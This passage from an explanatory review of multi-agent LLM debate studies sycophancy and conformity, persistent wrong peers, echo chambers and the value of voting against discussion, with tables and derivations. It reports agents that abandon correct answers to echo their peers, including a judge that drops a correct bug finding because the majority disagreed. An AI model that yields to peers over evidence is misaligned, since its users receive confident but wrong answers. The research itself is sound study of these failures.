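They also used two measures of individual agents. The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. The sycophancy score, from 0 to 100, is another model's rating of how far the agent echoes its peers instead of reasoning independently. The two were strongly correlated on CommonSenseQA (r = 0.90). Part of that correlation arises because the measures overlap, since an agent that drops a correct answer for a peer's wrong one is also likely to get a high sycophancy score.

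Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts to control how the agents behave. The prompts range from a "troublemaker", which puts accuracy ahead of agreement, to a "peacemaker", which tries to please the other agents even when that makes it less accurate. A troublemaker can still change its mind, because it is meant to be honest rather than stubborn.

On CommonSenseQA, the 45 combinations of prompts for two Qwen agents scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, with two peacemakers scoring lowest. The 81 combinations for Qwen and Llama scored between 78.95% and 82.06%, with two troublemakers scoring highest. In other settings the best panels mixed the two types, such as one peacemaker with two troublemakers. This makes sense if a panel needs one agent that keeps its answer and another that will adopt it. But the top score among 81 combinations is partly luck, and the best Qwen and Llama combination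 beat the same pair without special prompts by only about a point. It also scored below either model alone.

Agents became more sycophantic after the first round, much as agents in the three-model panels resisted less in the second round.

An experiment by Nilayam and colleagues comes closer to isolating persistence. Two Gemma-3-12B agents answered questions that require several facts, alongside a weaker Qwen-7B agent told to defend a particular wrong answer throughout. The first exchange did little measurable harm, but by the fourth round the Gemma agents had lost 4.5 points relative to a panel of three ordinary Gemmas. When the persistent agent was a third Gemma instead, they lost 9.5. A persistent weak peer can evidently do damage, but an equally capable one does more. The same problem can arise without such instructions, since a model that is confidently wrong will defend its answer anyway.

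A correct agent that keeps its answer can help other agents keep theirs. *Who Convinced Whom?* cites work by Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often models yielded. So in the third loss in the fence example, where A holds out and loses the vote, A's persistence could still stop another agent from giving up the correct answer.

### Teams that know who the expert is

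If agents go wrong because they can't tell who is right, telling them which agent is best should help. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that talked freely for four rounds and then voted.

In one task, teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had received NASA's reasoning about each item. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which it differs from NASA's. The expert's own error was about 15. Teams that didn't know who the expert was had an error of 25.1, and teams that did know had an error of 25.4, even though their prompt told them to adopt the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. When all four agents had the expert information, the error was only 16.2, so the harm came from the three agents who knew less, not from discussion itself.

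Transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their experts by compromising. In one, the expert explains that a heating unit is of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature, and another agent proposes moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams fell further short of their experts when non-experts proposed more compromises (r = 0.55) and when experts conceded more (r = 0.58), though these correlations don't establish that compromise caused the shortfall. Agents also can't compromise this way on multiple-choice questions, where there is no answer between options B and D.

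Pappu and colleagues also gave mixed teams 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Team members ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table includes the standard debate protocol for comparison.

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Vote without discussion | Standard debate | Free discussion | Free discussion, expert named | At least one agent correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
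| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 83% | 87% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 73% | 80% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 44% | 48% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 14% | 26% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 61% | 70% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

The paper's headline result, that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts, compares free discussion with the last column, which assumes that someone picks out a correct agent on every question. Free discussion was only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single member on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on MATH-500.

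They conclude that teams mainly fail to use expertise, not to identify it. That fits the Moon task but not most of these benchmarks. Naming the expert raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five, and on GPQA, SimpleQA and MATH-500 it closed more than half of the gap to the last column. The hint was strong because the named expert was an agent that had answered that particular question correctly, if any agent had. This suggests that on questions with a single right answer, agents can make good use of a reliable sign of who is right, which ordinary debate doesn't provide.

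### When a mixed panel gains

Standard debate beat voting without discussion by 4 to 12 points on all five benchmarks in that table. Each team had one or two members well ahead of the weakest, and discussion let the others benefit from their answers. But compared with the team's best member alone, debate was ahead by 0.5 and 2 points on two benchmarks and behind by 3 to 4 points on the other three.

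Nilayam and colleagues measured this transfer by replacing one agent in a panel of three copies of the same model with a different model. They then measured how much more the two remaining agents improved after the first exchange, across nine combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks. The original agents gained an average of 9.6 points in the six combinations where the replacement was stronger, and 0.5 points in the three where it was weaker.

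The gain was roughly proportional to the product of two quantities:

> gain for the weaker agents ∝ newcomer's lead in accuracy × reception

Reception is the chance that a wrong agent becomes correct when the newcomer started out correct. The formula fits closely partly because both sides of it count some of the same corrections. In a more convincing test, Qwen-7B agents gained 7.9 points from a peer that led them by 9.1 points and 16.9 points from one that led them by 21.5, while reception stayed at about 61%. The formula, fitted to the other nine combinations, had predicted a gain of 15.1 points in the second case.

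So two strong agents lost nothing on average from a weaker peer in mathematics. This agrees with the small change for two GPTs and a Mistral on GSM8K, and suggests that a weak peer is most harmful where agents can't check its reasoning. On the multi-fact questions, an ordinary Qwen-7B peer that was 10.8 points less accurate than two Gemma agents raised their repair rate by 9.7 points and their loss rate by 9.3, and the net gain in accuracy was only 1.2 points.

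*ARMOR-MAD* (2026) reports that panels of different models did far better than copies of one model on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and that giving the copies different reasoning styles barely narrowed the gap. The paper attributes this to the copies lacking the same facts. But the mixed panels may have done better just because they included a better model.

*The Cost of Consensus* compared ten-agent teams split evenly between two models with the better of the two same-model teams. Three of the four mixed teams trailed by 12 to 25 points after debate and by 11 to 26 points after private revision. Since the gap was similar without discussion, most of it came from combining the two models' votes. The exception was Llama with Ministral on difficult arithmetic, which scored 62.0% after debate, compared with 39.3% for the better same-model team and 50.0% for the same mixed team after private revision. Each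 result comes from a single run on 100 questions.

To be justified, a mixed debate has to beat its stronger model, not just the weaker one. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the panel's majority never did better than the strong member's best round in that debate. On another 4.7 to 23.0% of questions, at least one agent had the correct answer but the panel didn't adopt it. Across nine panels with a stronger peer, five rounds of answers used a median of 62 times as many tokens as asking that peer once. The debate's best round beat the peer's first answer in only three of those panels.

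## How debate turns into an echo chamber

A debate becomes an echo chamber when the repetition of one answer influences the agents more than the question and the other answers do. This can happen even if the agents are equally capable and none is stubborn, when they treat each response they read as evidence. If three agents make the same mistake for the same reason, the others may count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

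### How an agent weighs what it reads

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), built a mathematical model of this process in which an agent first infers a hidden "concept" behind the question, then writes a response that fits it. For the 60-metre fence with a post every 5 metres, the correct concept might be "count the posts", which leads to 13, and the wrong one "count the gaps", which leads to 12. The agent gives each concept a weight according to how likely it seems to be right.

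In a debate round the agent also reads all n responses from the previous round, including its own. Each response multiplies the weight of every concept by the probability that the concept would have produced that response. The paper's central lemma, in words, is:

> weight of a concept = P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)
>
> P(new response) ∝ sum over all concepts of P(new response | concept) × weight of the concept

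Here P(A | B) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to A given B, and "∝" means "is proportional to". An agent answering alone would use only P(concept) and P(question | concept). The remaining factors represent the influence of the panel's responses. The lemma assumes that the question and the responses affect what the agent writes only through the concept it infers.

Suppose the fence question alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for "count the posts", and each response is twice as likely under the concept it expresses as under the other. Then each answer of 13 doubles the odds for the correct concept, and each answer of 12 halves them.

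| Responses the agent reads | Calculation | Odds for the correct concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong | 4 × 2 × ½ × ½ | 2 to 1 |
| 1 correct, 4 wrong | 4 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ | 1 to 2 |
| 2 correct, 3 wrong | 4 × 2² × (½)³ | 2 to 1 |
| 10 correct, 15 wrong | 4 × 2¹⁰ × (½)¹⁵ | 1 to 8 |

The correct answer keeps its lead when one agent in a panel of three is correct, but loses it when only one in a panel of five is. In the last two rows, 40% of the responses are correct, but only the larger panel misleads the agent. This is because the question counts once regardless of panel size, and in this example it has the same weight as two responses.

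In the model, a better argument can have a larger multiplier, so the outcome depends on more than the number of responses on each side. If the lone correct response in a panel of five explained the first post so clearly that the response was eight times as likely under the correct concept, the odds would be 4 × 8 × (½)⁴, or 2 to 1 for the truth. In a very large panel with 40% correct responses, each correct response would have to multiply the odds by more than 2.8 to outweigh wrong responses that each halve them.

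This may be why theorists disagree about debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a Bayesian proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate converges to the truth if it starts from a correct seed. It contrasts this with Choi and colleagues' model, also Bayesian, in which debate brings no expected improvement. The benefit of debate depends largely on whether correct responses are more convincing than wrong ones.

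### Counting the same evidence more than once

Multiplying in this way is sound if the responses are independent evidence, as they would be if four people had each walked along the fence and counted the posts. Four copies of a model that all divided 60 by 5 provide closer to one piece of evidence than four. If the agent in the panel of five treated the four matching answers as a single response, its odds for the truth would be 4 × 2 × ½, or 4 to 1, instead of 1 to 2.

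The problem gets worse after the first exchange, because agents then react to one another's reactions. Suppose the correct agent gives in and all five agents now answer 12. In the next round, the odds for the correct concept become 4 × (½)⁵ = 1/8, or 8 to 1 for the wrong one, although no agent has learned anything new about the fence.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) argues that how a report should change a belief depends on whether it introduces new evidence or relies on evidence already given. Two transcripts that rest on the same evidence should lead to the same belief, even if one repeats that evidence ten times. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that journalism's two-source rule similarly counts independent sources, not publications. It also describes work by Schuster and colleagues (2026) in which models preferred institutional sources,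 but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. The standard debate prompt doesn't tell an agent which of its peers' answers are independent.

### What the theorems prove

Estornell and Liu prove three results about panels of this kind.

As more copies of one model join a debate, the debate freezes: the probability that the leading concept changes from one round to the next approaches zero as the number of agents grows without limit. This assumes that all the agents have identical settings and read every response. The published proof shows only that the copies agree on one concept within a round, but the remaining step is short. Once every agent writes from the same concept, their responses fit that concept better than any other, so it leads again in the next round. The theorem applies whether the concept is right or wrong, so a panel that starts mostly correct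 could freeze on the truth.

Repeated answers can also outweigh the question. If m responses point to the same concept, and m grows while the number of other responses stays fixed, the agent's next response comes to depend on that concept alone. The proof treats the m responses as exact duplicates. Each duplicate lowers the weight of every other concept relative to the repeated one, so enough duplicates can overcome any advantage the question gave another concept.

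Finally, accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. An agent has a misconception, in the paper's sense, if it finds a wrong concept the better explanation for more than half of the questions that come from the correct concept. In the proof, such an agent behaves like an unbiased agent that has read one extra message supporting the wrong concept. Suppose that message changed the starting odds in the fence example from 4 to 1 for the truth to 4 to 1 against it. The truth would then lead only if correct responses outnumbered wrong ones by at least three, so in a panel of three, every agent would already have to be correct.

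This last theorem compares panels with more and fewer misled agents, so it doesn't imply that debating is worse than not debating. In the paper's experiments, six copies of a model did better after ten rounds of debate than a single agent in 15 of 16 comparisons, but the researchers did not compare the debate results with the initial vote.

### Misconceptions that models share

In the paper's example of a shared misconception, the models correctly connected the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all gave the same wrong answer. A debate between them has no correct minority answer to lose, and the agents confirm each other's mistake.

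Using different models may not prevent an echo chamber. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions. The models did not debate, but a debate between different models would start from answers like these.

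*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies can also share mistakes. On one public set of benchmark results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Choosing stronger models for a panel may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that no other agent will catch.

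### How well the model fits real agents

Estornell and Liu tested whether agents follow a majority by showing a model 11 responses. They had prompted some of the responding models to argue for a target answer and the rest for a different one. The more responses supported the target, the more likely the model was to give it.

This confirms that agents move toward the majority's answer, but it is weaker evidence that majorities mislead them, because the target answer was sometimes correct. The target was "Yes" on a set of yes-or-no questions and option A on MMLU. On arithmetic questions it was the correct answer minus 30, which was always wrong. The experiment also had no comparison condition in which agents revised their answers privately.

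Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, measured the influence of individual messages by removing or scrambling one and recalculating the probability of each answer. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected the receiving agent's answer and 1.2% introduced an error. For Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered average accuracy. Communication can therefore spread either correct answers or errors, depending on the panel, which is consistent with the mathematical model.

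Other behaviour is harder to reconcile with the mathematical model. In that model, agents gain confidence in an answer with each peer who supports it, but Llama-3.1-70B often went against unanimous peers in the experiments by Weng and colleagues. The theorems also assume panels of unlimited size, so they describe a tendency and don't predict how three or five agents will behave. Finally, the mathematical model attributes convergence to the responses that agents read, but real agents can converge without reading any.

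### Seven judges agree after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 programs were correct. Running each program against a full set of tests gave the true answer. After round 0, the judges debated for three rounds. In each round, every judge read the other six's verdicts and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning, without names and in random order.

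Shu tracked the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in all rounds. The share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first debate round and reached 99.3% by the third. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, because the debate corrected two wrong verdicts and overturned no correct ones.

The panel was wrong about 24 programs before the debate and 22 after it. At first only 8 of the wrong verdicts were unanimous, but by the end all 22 were. In a smaller test on 141 competition mathematics problems, one debate round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from 1 to 7.

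When judges changed their verdict in the first debate round, they adopted the majority verdict of their peers 96.3% of the time (260 of 270 changes, excluding cases where the peers were tied). One judge had correctly found a bug but dropped its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Some judges changed their verdicts much more often than others. On programs used to compare real and invented peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading real peers' responses, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%.

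### Most of the agreement forms without peers

Shu also ran the first debate round under three other conditions, which help test whether the 96.3% figure reflects conformity, as it appears to. In private revision, each judge carefully reconsidered its verdict alone. In the bare-label condition, it received its peers' real verdicts without any reasoning. In the third, it received random verdicts with stock justifications, attributed to invented peers.

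The table covers the 280 programs that had readable verdicts in every condition. The counts, and the percentages for bare labels and full debate, are calculated from the reported figures.

| Condition | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the 280 programs | Share of full debate's increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 0 | 121 | 43.2% | – |
| Private revision | 234 | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Invented peers, random verdicts | 219 | 78.2% | 69.0% |
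| Real verdicts, no reasoning | 251 | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 263 | 93.9% | 100% |

Private revision alone produced about four fifths of the increase. Showing the judges their peers' verdicts made another 17 programs unanimous, and adding the reasoning made another 12, or 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The reasoning might have had more effect if Shu had shown more than 400 characters of it.

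The judges changed about as many verdicts in private as in full debate. Since private revision made so many more panels unanimous, many of those changes must also have gone towards the majority, even though no judge could see the majority verdict. A judge that switches to its peers' verdict during debate might therefore have switched anyway. Perhaps reviewing a program again leads different models to notice the same features, or to be misled by the same ones.

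Shu also reports that 89.5% of the changes made with invented peers followed the random majority. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the real judges' verdicts. When six invented peers didn't tie, their majority verdict would therefore be "correct" about 99% of the time. The figure mostly shows that judges moved towards "correct", which they may have done without the labels.

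Private revision doesn't always produce this much agreement. In Shu's experiment, it made the panel unanimous on at least 113 (71%) of the 159 programs that had divided it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, panels of three copies were unanimous on only about 36% of initially disputed questions after twelve rounds of private revision, compared with 94–99% after twelve rounds of debate. Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, which makes agreement easier, and the two experiments also used different prompts and models. How much peers contribute to agreement seems to vary widely between set-ups.

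### The contested cases that drop out

These figures leave out many of the programs that divided the judges most. Shu excluded a program as soon as any judge gave an unreadable response, which removed 277 of the 600 programs in the first debate round. The judges had split four to three at round 0 on 31.1% of the excluded programs, compared with 3.7% of the rest. The initial majority was right on 70.8% of the excluded programs and 92.0% of the rest.

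Among the 323 programs that survived the first debate round, unanimity rose from 38.7% at round 0 to 93.8%, an increase of 55.1 points. Using the round 0 figure for all 600 programs, 25.0%, as the baseline would overstate the increase as 68.8 points, because the surviving programs started with higher unanimity.

Following the same programs throughout, as Shu did, removes this error but leaves mostly easy cases. After one round, the judges would have been unanimous on about 50% of the original 600 programs if they had stayed divided on all 277 missing ones, and on about 97% if they had agreed on all of them. Even the lower figure is twice the initial 25%, but it is far from near-total agreement.

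One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 exclusions. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on Doubao, but the analysis covered only 298 programs and doesn't show that the pattern holds for the contested cases.

### A tipping point for shared bias

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrowed a model from physics to explain how a slight preference can take over a panel. Physicists use it to describe how tiny magnets in a material line up with their neighbours. Here the "magnets" are agents choosing between two options, with one option scored as +1 and the other as −1. If m is the panel's average score, then in the next round:

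> new m = tanh[(conformity × peers read × m + own leaning) / temperature]

Conformity measures how strongly each peer pulls on an agent, and temperature is the model's randomness setting. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, and for inputs near zero it returns almost the same number. When agents have no leaning of their own, each round therefore multiplies a small imbalance by roughly

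> conformity × peers read / temperature

If this multiplier is below 1, the imbalance fades, and if it is above 1, the imbalance grows until nearly all the agents agree. Suppose it is 2 and 55% of agents initially favour one option. Over the next four rounds, the share rises to 60%, 69%, 82% and 93%. With a multiplier of 0.5, the share would instead fall back towards 50%. If the agents also lean slightly towards one option, that can decide which side wins.

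The arithmetic resembles Estornell and Liu's because each additional peer multiplies an agent's odds by a fixed factor. If every response doubles the odds, as in the fence example, and the agent picks its answer with the probabilities those odds imply, conformity divided by temperature is about 0.35. Three peers would then be just enough to reach the tipping point. The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In panels of three to ten, chance differences between agents make the change gradual.

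Okawa tested the idea mainly on choices without a correct answer, such as picking one of two symbols or assigning a task to "Jane" or "John", so that any strong consensus had to be a bias. At low temperatures, panels turned weak preferences into near-complete agreement. Higher temperatures reduced that agreement. The pattern was similar in more realistic tasks. Below a temperature of about 0.5, ten agents choosing investments quickly converged on American assets, and panels of GPT-3.5 judging pairs of responses converged on those written by GPT-3.5.

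Temperature is an imperfect test of conformity. At a low temperature, an agent also picks its own favourite answer more consistently, so a panel of copies can agree without influencing one another. When Okawa estimated conformity from the transcripts, the GPT agents had negative values, which would rule out tipping in this model. Yet panels of GPT-4.1 Nano reached strong agreement at low temperatures. The growth in bias after the first exchange is stronger evidence of influence.

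More randomness also did little to prevent agreement in *The Cost of Consensus*, where ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated questions with known answers. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 reduced initial agreement by 3.1 points on difficult MMLU questions and 8.9 points on difficult arithmetic, but final agreement was statistically the same. Reading fewer peers had a limited effect too. On arithmetic, agents adopted their peers' most common answer 69.4% of the time when they read two peers and 73.4% when they read nine. Okawa's multiplier would be 4.5 times as large with nine peers as with two, so either this panel was far above the threshold in both cases or each extra peer adds less than the formula assumes.

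Okawa also predicted that mixing models would weaken the consensus, and found that it did in panels of GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek V3. But Shu's seven different judges agreed almost completely after one round, so mixing models is evidently not enough on its own to prevent consensus.

When a question has a correct answer, agents may lean towards it, and conformity could then lead the whole panel to agree on it. This model and Estornell and Liu's both imply that the same process can make a panel unanimous on a wrong answer, though neither implies that consensus is usually wrong.

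### How much a unanimous answer is worth

Unanimity is evidence of correctness only to the extent that panels agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong. The figures for the 291 programs that Shu followed allow a direct comparison:

| | Correct verdicts that were unanimous | Wrong verdicts that were unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before debate | 107 of 267 (40%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
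| After three debate rounds | 267 of 269 (99%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |

After the debate, unanimous verdicts were still right 92.4% of the time, but this was the same as the panel's overall accuracy, so knowing that the judges agreed added no information. Agreement was only slightly informative before the debate, probably in part because the most contested programs are missing. Across all 600 programs, a four-to-three vote at round 0 was right 65.3% of the time and a wider margin 85.5% of the time, so initial disagreement was a useful warning.

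*Who Convinced Whom?* measured how far agents' successes and failures depend on one another. If ρ is the correlation between whether one agent is correct and whether another is, a panel of three is worth

> effective independent voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

For three agents, the effective number of independent voters is 3 when they make mistakes independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided the panel, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after private revision. A low number means that the second and third agents provide almost no confirmation of the first, but it isn't necessarily a failure, since a debate that corrected every mistake would also leave the agents in complete agreement.

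After three rounds, panels that debated were unanimously wrong more often than panels that revised privately, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When a panel started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, so its final agreement often gives a user little more information than the initial majority vote.

The agents' own confidence does not reliably identify the correct answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, correct agents reported higher confidence than wrong ones, but the gap was smaller after debate than after private revision in all six combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B on difficult MMLU questions, the gap was 1.4 points out of 100 after debate and 4.2 after private revision.

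Agreement at round 0, before the agents have read each other's answers, is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement in later rounds, because no agent has copied another. But agents that share a misconception can still all give the same wrong answer.

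## Whether the gains come from voting or from discussion

If agreement after a debate is weak evidence that an answer is right, the case for debating has to rest on accuracy. But a debate does more than let agents talk. It also collects several answers and gives every agent another attempt, and either of those could raise accuracy without any discussion. Comparing a debating panel with a single agent lumps all of this together. Separating it takes several comparisons:

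| Comparison | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- |
| Initial vote against a single agent | The value of collecting several answers |
| Vote after private revision against initial vote | The value of another attempt |
| Vote after debate against vote after private revision | The value of reading peers |
| Vote after debate against a larger initial vote of equal cost | Whether the computation was well spent |

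Cost matters because five agents that debate for two rounds write 15 responses, and each agent also has to read five responses in every debate round. For the same money, a user could collect at least 15 separate answers and take a vote. None of the studies below makes all four comparisons, so the answer has to come from combining their results.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with the initial vote in panels of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. In one design, every agent read all the other agents' responses. In another, each agent read only some of them, and in the third, a central agent merged the responses. They ran each design for two, three and five rounds.

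For each model, the table shows accuracy for the debate setup with the best average. For Qwen that was the standard design, and for Llama it was the one in which agents read only some of their peers' responses. Both used two rounds. The arithmetic questions are expressions of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f. In HellaSwag, agents choose how a passage continues, and in HH-RLHF, they choose which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

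| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen, best debate | Qwen, initial vote | Llama alone | Llama, best debate | Llama, initial vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
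| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| CommonSenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.05% | 73.77% | 76.91% | 62.03% | 69.90% | 72.42% |
| Average without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

For Qwen, the initial vote beat the best debate by an average of 3.1 points across seven benchmarks. The arithmetic benchmark accounts for all of that gap, because debate trailed by 23 points there, which lowers its overall average by 3.3 points. On the other six, debate was ahead by an average of 0.2 points, or behind by 0.4 if its formal logic score was 52.4%, as the paper reports elsewhere, instead of 55.6%. Either way, the two methods were nearly tied on those six, so Qwen's overall average makes voting look better than it was on most tasks.

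With Llama, by contrast, voting beat debate on six of the seven benchmarks, and removing arithmetic only reduces its average lead from 2.5 points to 2.3. The comparison also favours debate a little, because it uses the best of nine versions of debate, picked after the scores were known, and debate had three times as many responses.

On the arithmetic questions, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, but agents in the debate averaged only 54.0% in the first round that Choi and colleagues list, which appears to come after the first exchange. Reading their peers' responses seems to have made the agents much worse at sums they could do alone. Some of their answers may also have become unreadable rather than wrong.

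The method used to extract answers can determine whether voting or debate scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the initial vote beat the two-round debate on GSM8K by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they instead used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original experiments, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. A debate gives a model more chances to state its answer in a form a program can read, so some of the early reported gains from debate may come from better formatting.

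In further tests, voting and debate mostly scored about the same. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and 94.0% by debating, compared with 75.7% for a single agent. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the best debate were within a point of each other on all four benchmarks tested. Debate beat voting most clearly when Qwen agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. They scored 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for the vote. Roles didn't help on GSM8K, where the vote still led by almost 5 points.

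### What a vote can and cannot do

Choi and colleagues also prove that voting works when the correct answer is the one a model is most likely to give. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the commonest wrong one, K the number of options and N the number of agents answering independently. If N is larger than K / Δ², then:

> chance that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp[−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²]

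As N grows, the probability that a plurality vote is correct approaches 1, even if each agent is right less than half the time. But the theorem applies only to large groups. With four options and a model that gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the most common wrong answer 20% of the time, the group must have more than 100 agents.

A second bound covers small panels whose agents are each right with a probability p above one half:

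> chance that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp[−2N × (p − ½)²]

For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, this bound guarantees only 33% accuracy. The true accuracy is 84%, so the bound is correct but very loose.

Both results depend on the model giving the correct answer more often than any other. When its most common answer is wrong, adding voters makes the panel more likely to choose that answer, and the vote discards any correct answer held by a minority. If discussion has an advantage over voting, it should appear on these questions.

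### A model in which talk changes nothing on average

To explain the experimental results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer (formally, a Dirichlet distribution). An agent with counts of 2 for the correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, written (2, 1), gives the correct answer with probability 2/3. In a debate round, the agent reads everyone's latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each.

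In an example with three agents, each starts with counts (2, 1). They answer independently at round 0. All three then update on the same answers, so they end up with the same new counts.

| Correct answers at round 0 | Probability | New counts | New belief in the correct answer | Chance that the next vote is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 5/6 | 92.6% |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 4/6 | 74.1% |
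| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 3/6 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 2/6 | 25.9% |

The average new belief is:

> (8 × 5/6 + 12 × 4/6 + 6 × 3/6 + 1 × 2/6) / 27 = 2/3

The paper's central theorem is that an agent's belief in the correct answer behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Any particular debate may raise or lower that belief, but on average it stays where it started.

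Debate can make the panel's vote less accurate even if it leaves the average agent as accurate as before. Before the debate, a vote of three agents is right 20/27 of the time, or 74.1%. Averaging the last column of the table gives 72.4% after one round, and the same calculation gives 71.8% after two. Voting works by cancelling out independent errors, and the agents' errors are no longer independent once they have all read the same answers. If all three agents started right, the next vote improves by 18.5 points, but if only one did, it drops by 24.1.

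The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents arranged in a ring, each reading only its neighbours, generally don't, because after one round they have seen different answers. In a panel of different models, a single agent's belief can drift towards the others', but the panel's pooled belief still stays the same on average if all the agents read one another and hold the same total number of counts.

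Real debates come fairly close to this. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from each of several starting rounds, and compared the average accuracy before and after. The six changes ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 2.3. Over a full five-round debate, accuracy stayed nearly flat on most benchmarks, although Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. But if that series begins after the first exchange, it leaves out the round in which agents first read their peers' answers, and so it also leaves out the collapse on arithmetic.

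The model also assumes the point under dispute. Each peer's answer adds one count, whether or not it is right and however good the argument behind it, so a correct answer can win only by luck. The theorem therefore shows what follows if agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but it doesn't show that they can't. The researchers also find that debate easily beats voting when they lock correct answers in place.

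### The case for discussion

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove the opposite result, that debate is right more often than the initial vote. They use the same kind of model as Estornell and Liu, in which each agent infers a hidden concept behind the question. Their proof assumes that:

- the question is more likely to arise under the correct concept than under any wrong one
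- the correct concept is more likely than any wrong one to lead to the right answer
- every agent gives every concept at least some chance
- the responses are independent once the concept is fixed
- at least one response at round 0 fits the correct concept better than any other.

The last of these is the "seed" that the debate can amplify. The first is a strong assumption because it rules out the shared misconceptions that make panels agree on errors. Independence is also doubtful once agents have read one another's responses, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying would break it.

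Even when all five assumptions hold, a seed may not survive a particular debate. The fence example can satisfy them, but with one correct response and four wrong ones, the agent ended up favouring the wrong concept by 2 to 1. So the theorem is at most a claim about averages over many questions.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* attributes the conflict between the two theorems largely to the seed, and proposes that a lead agent consult a peer only when its confidence in its own answer is low.

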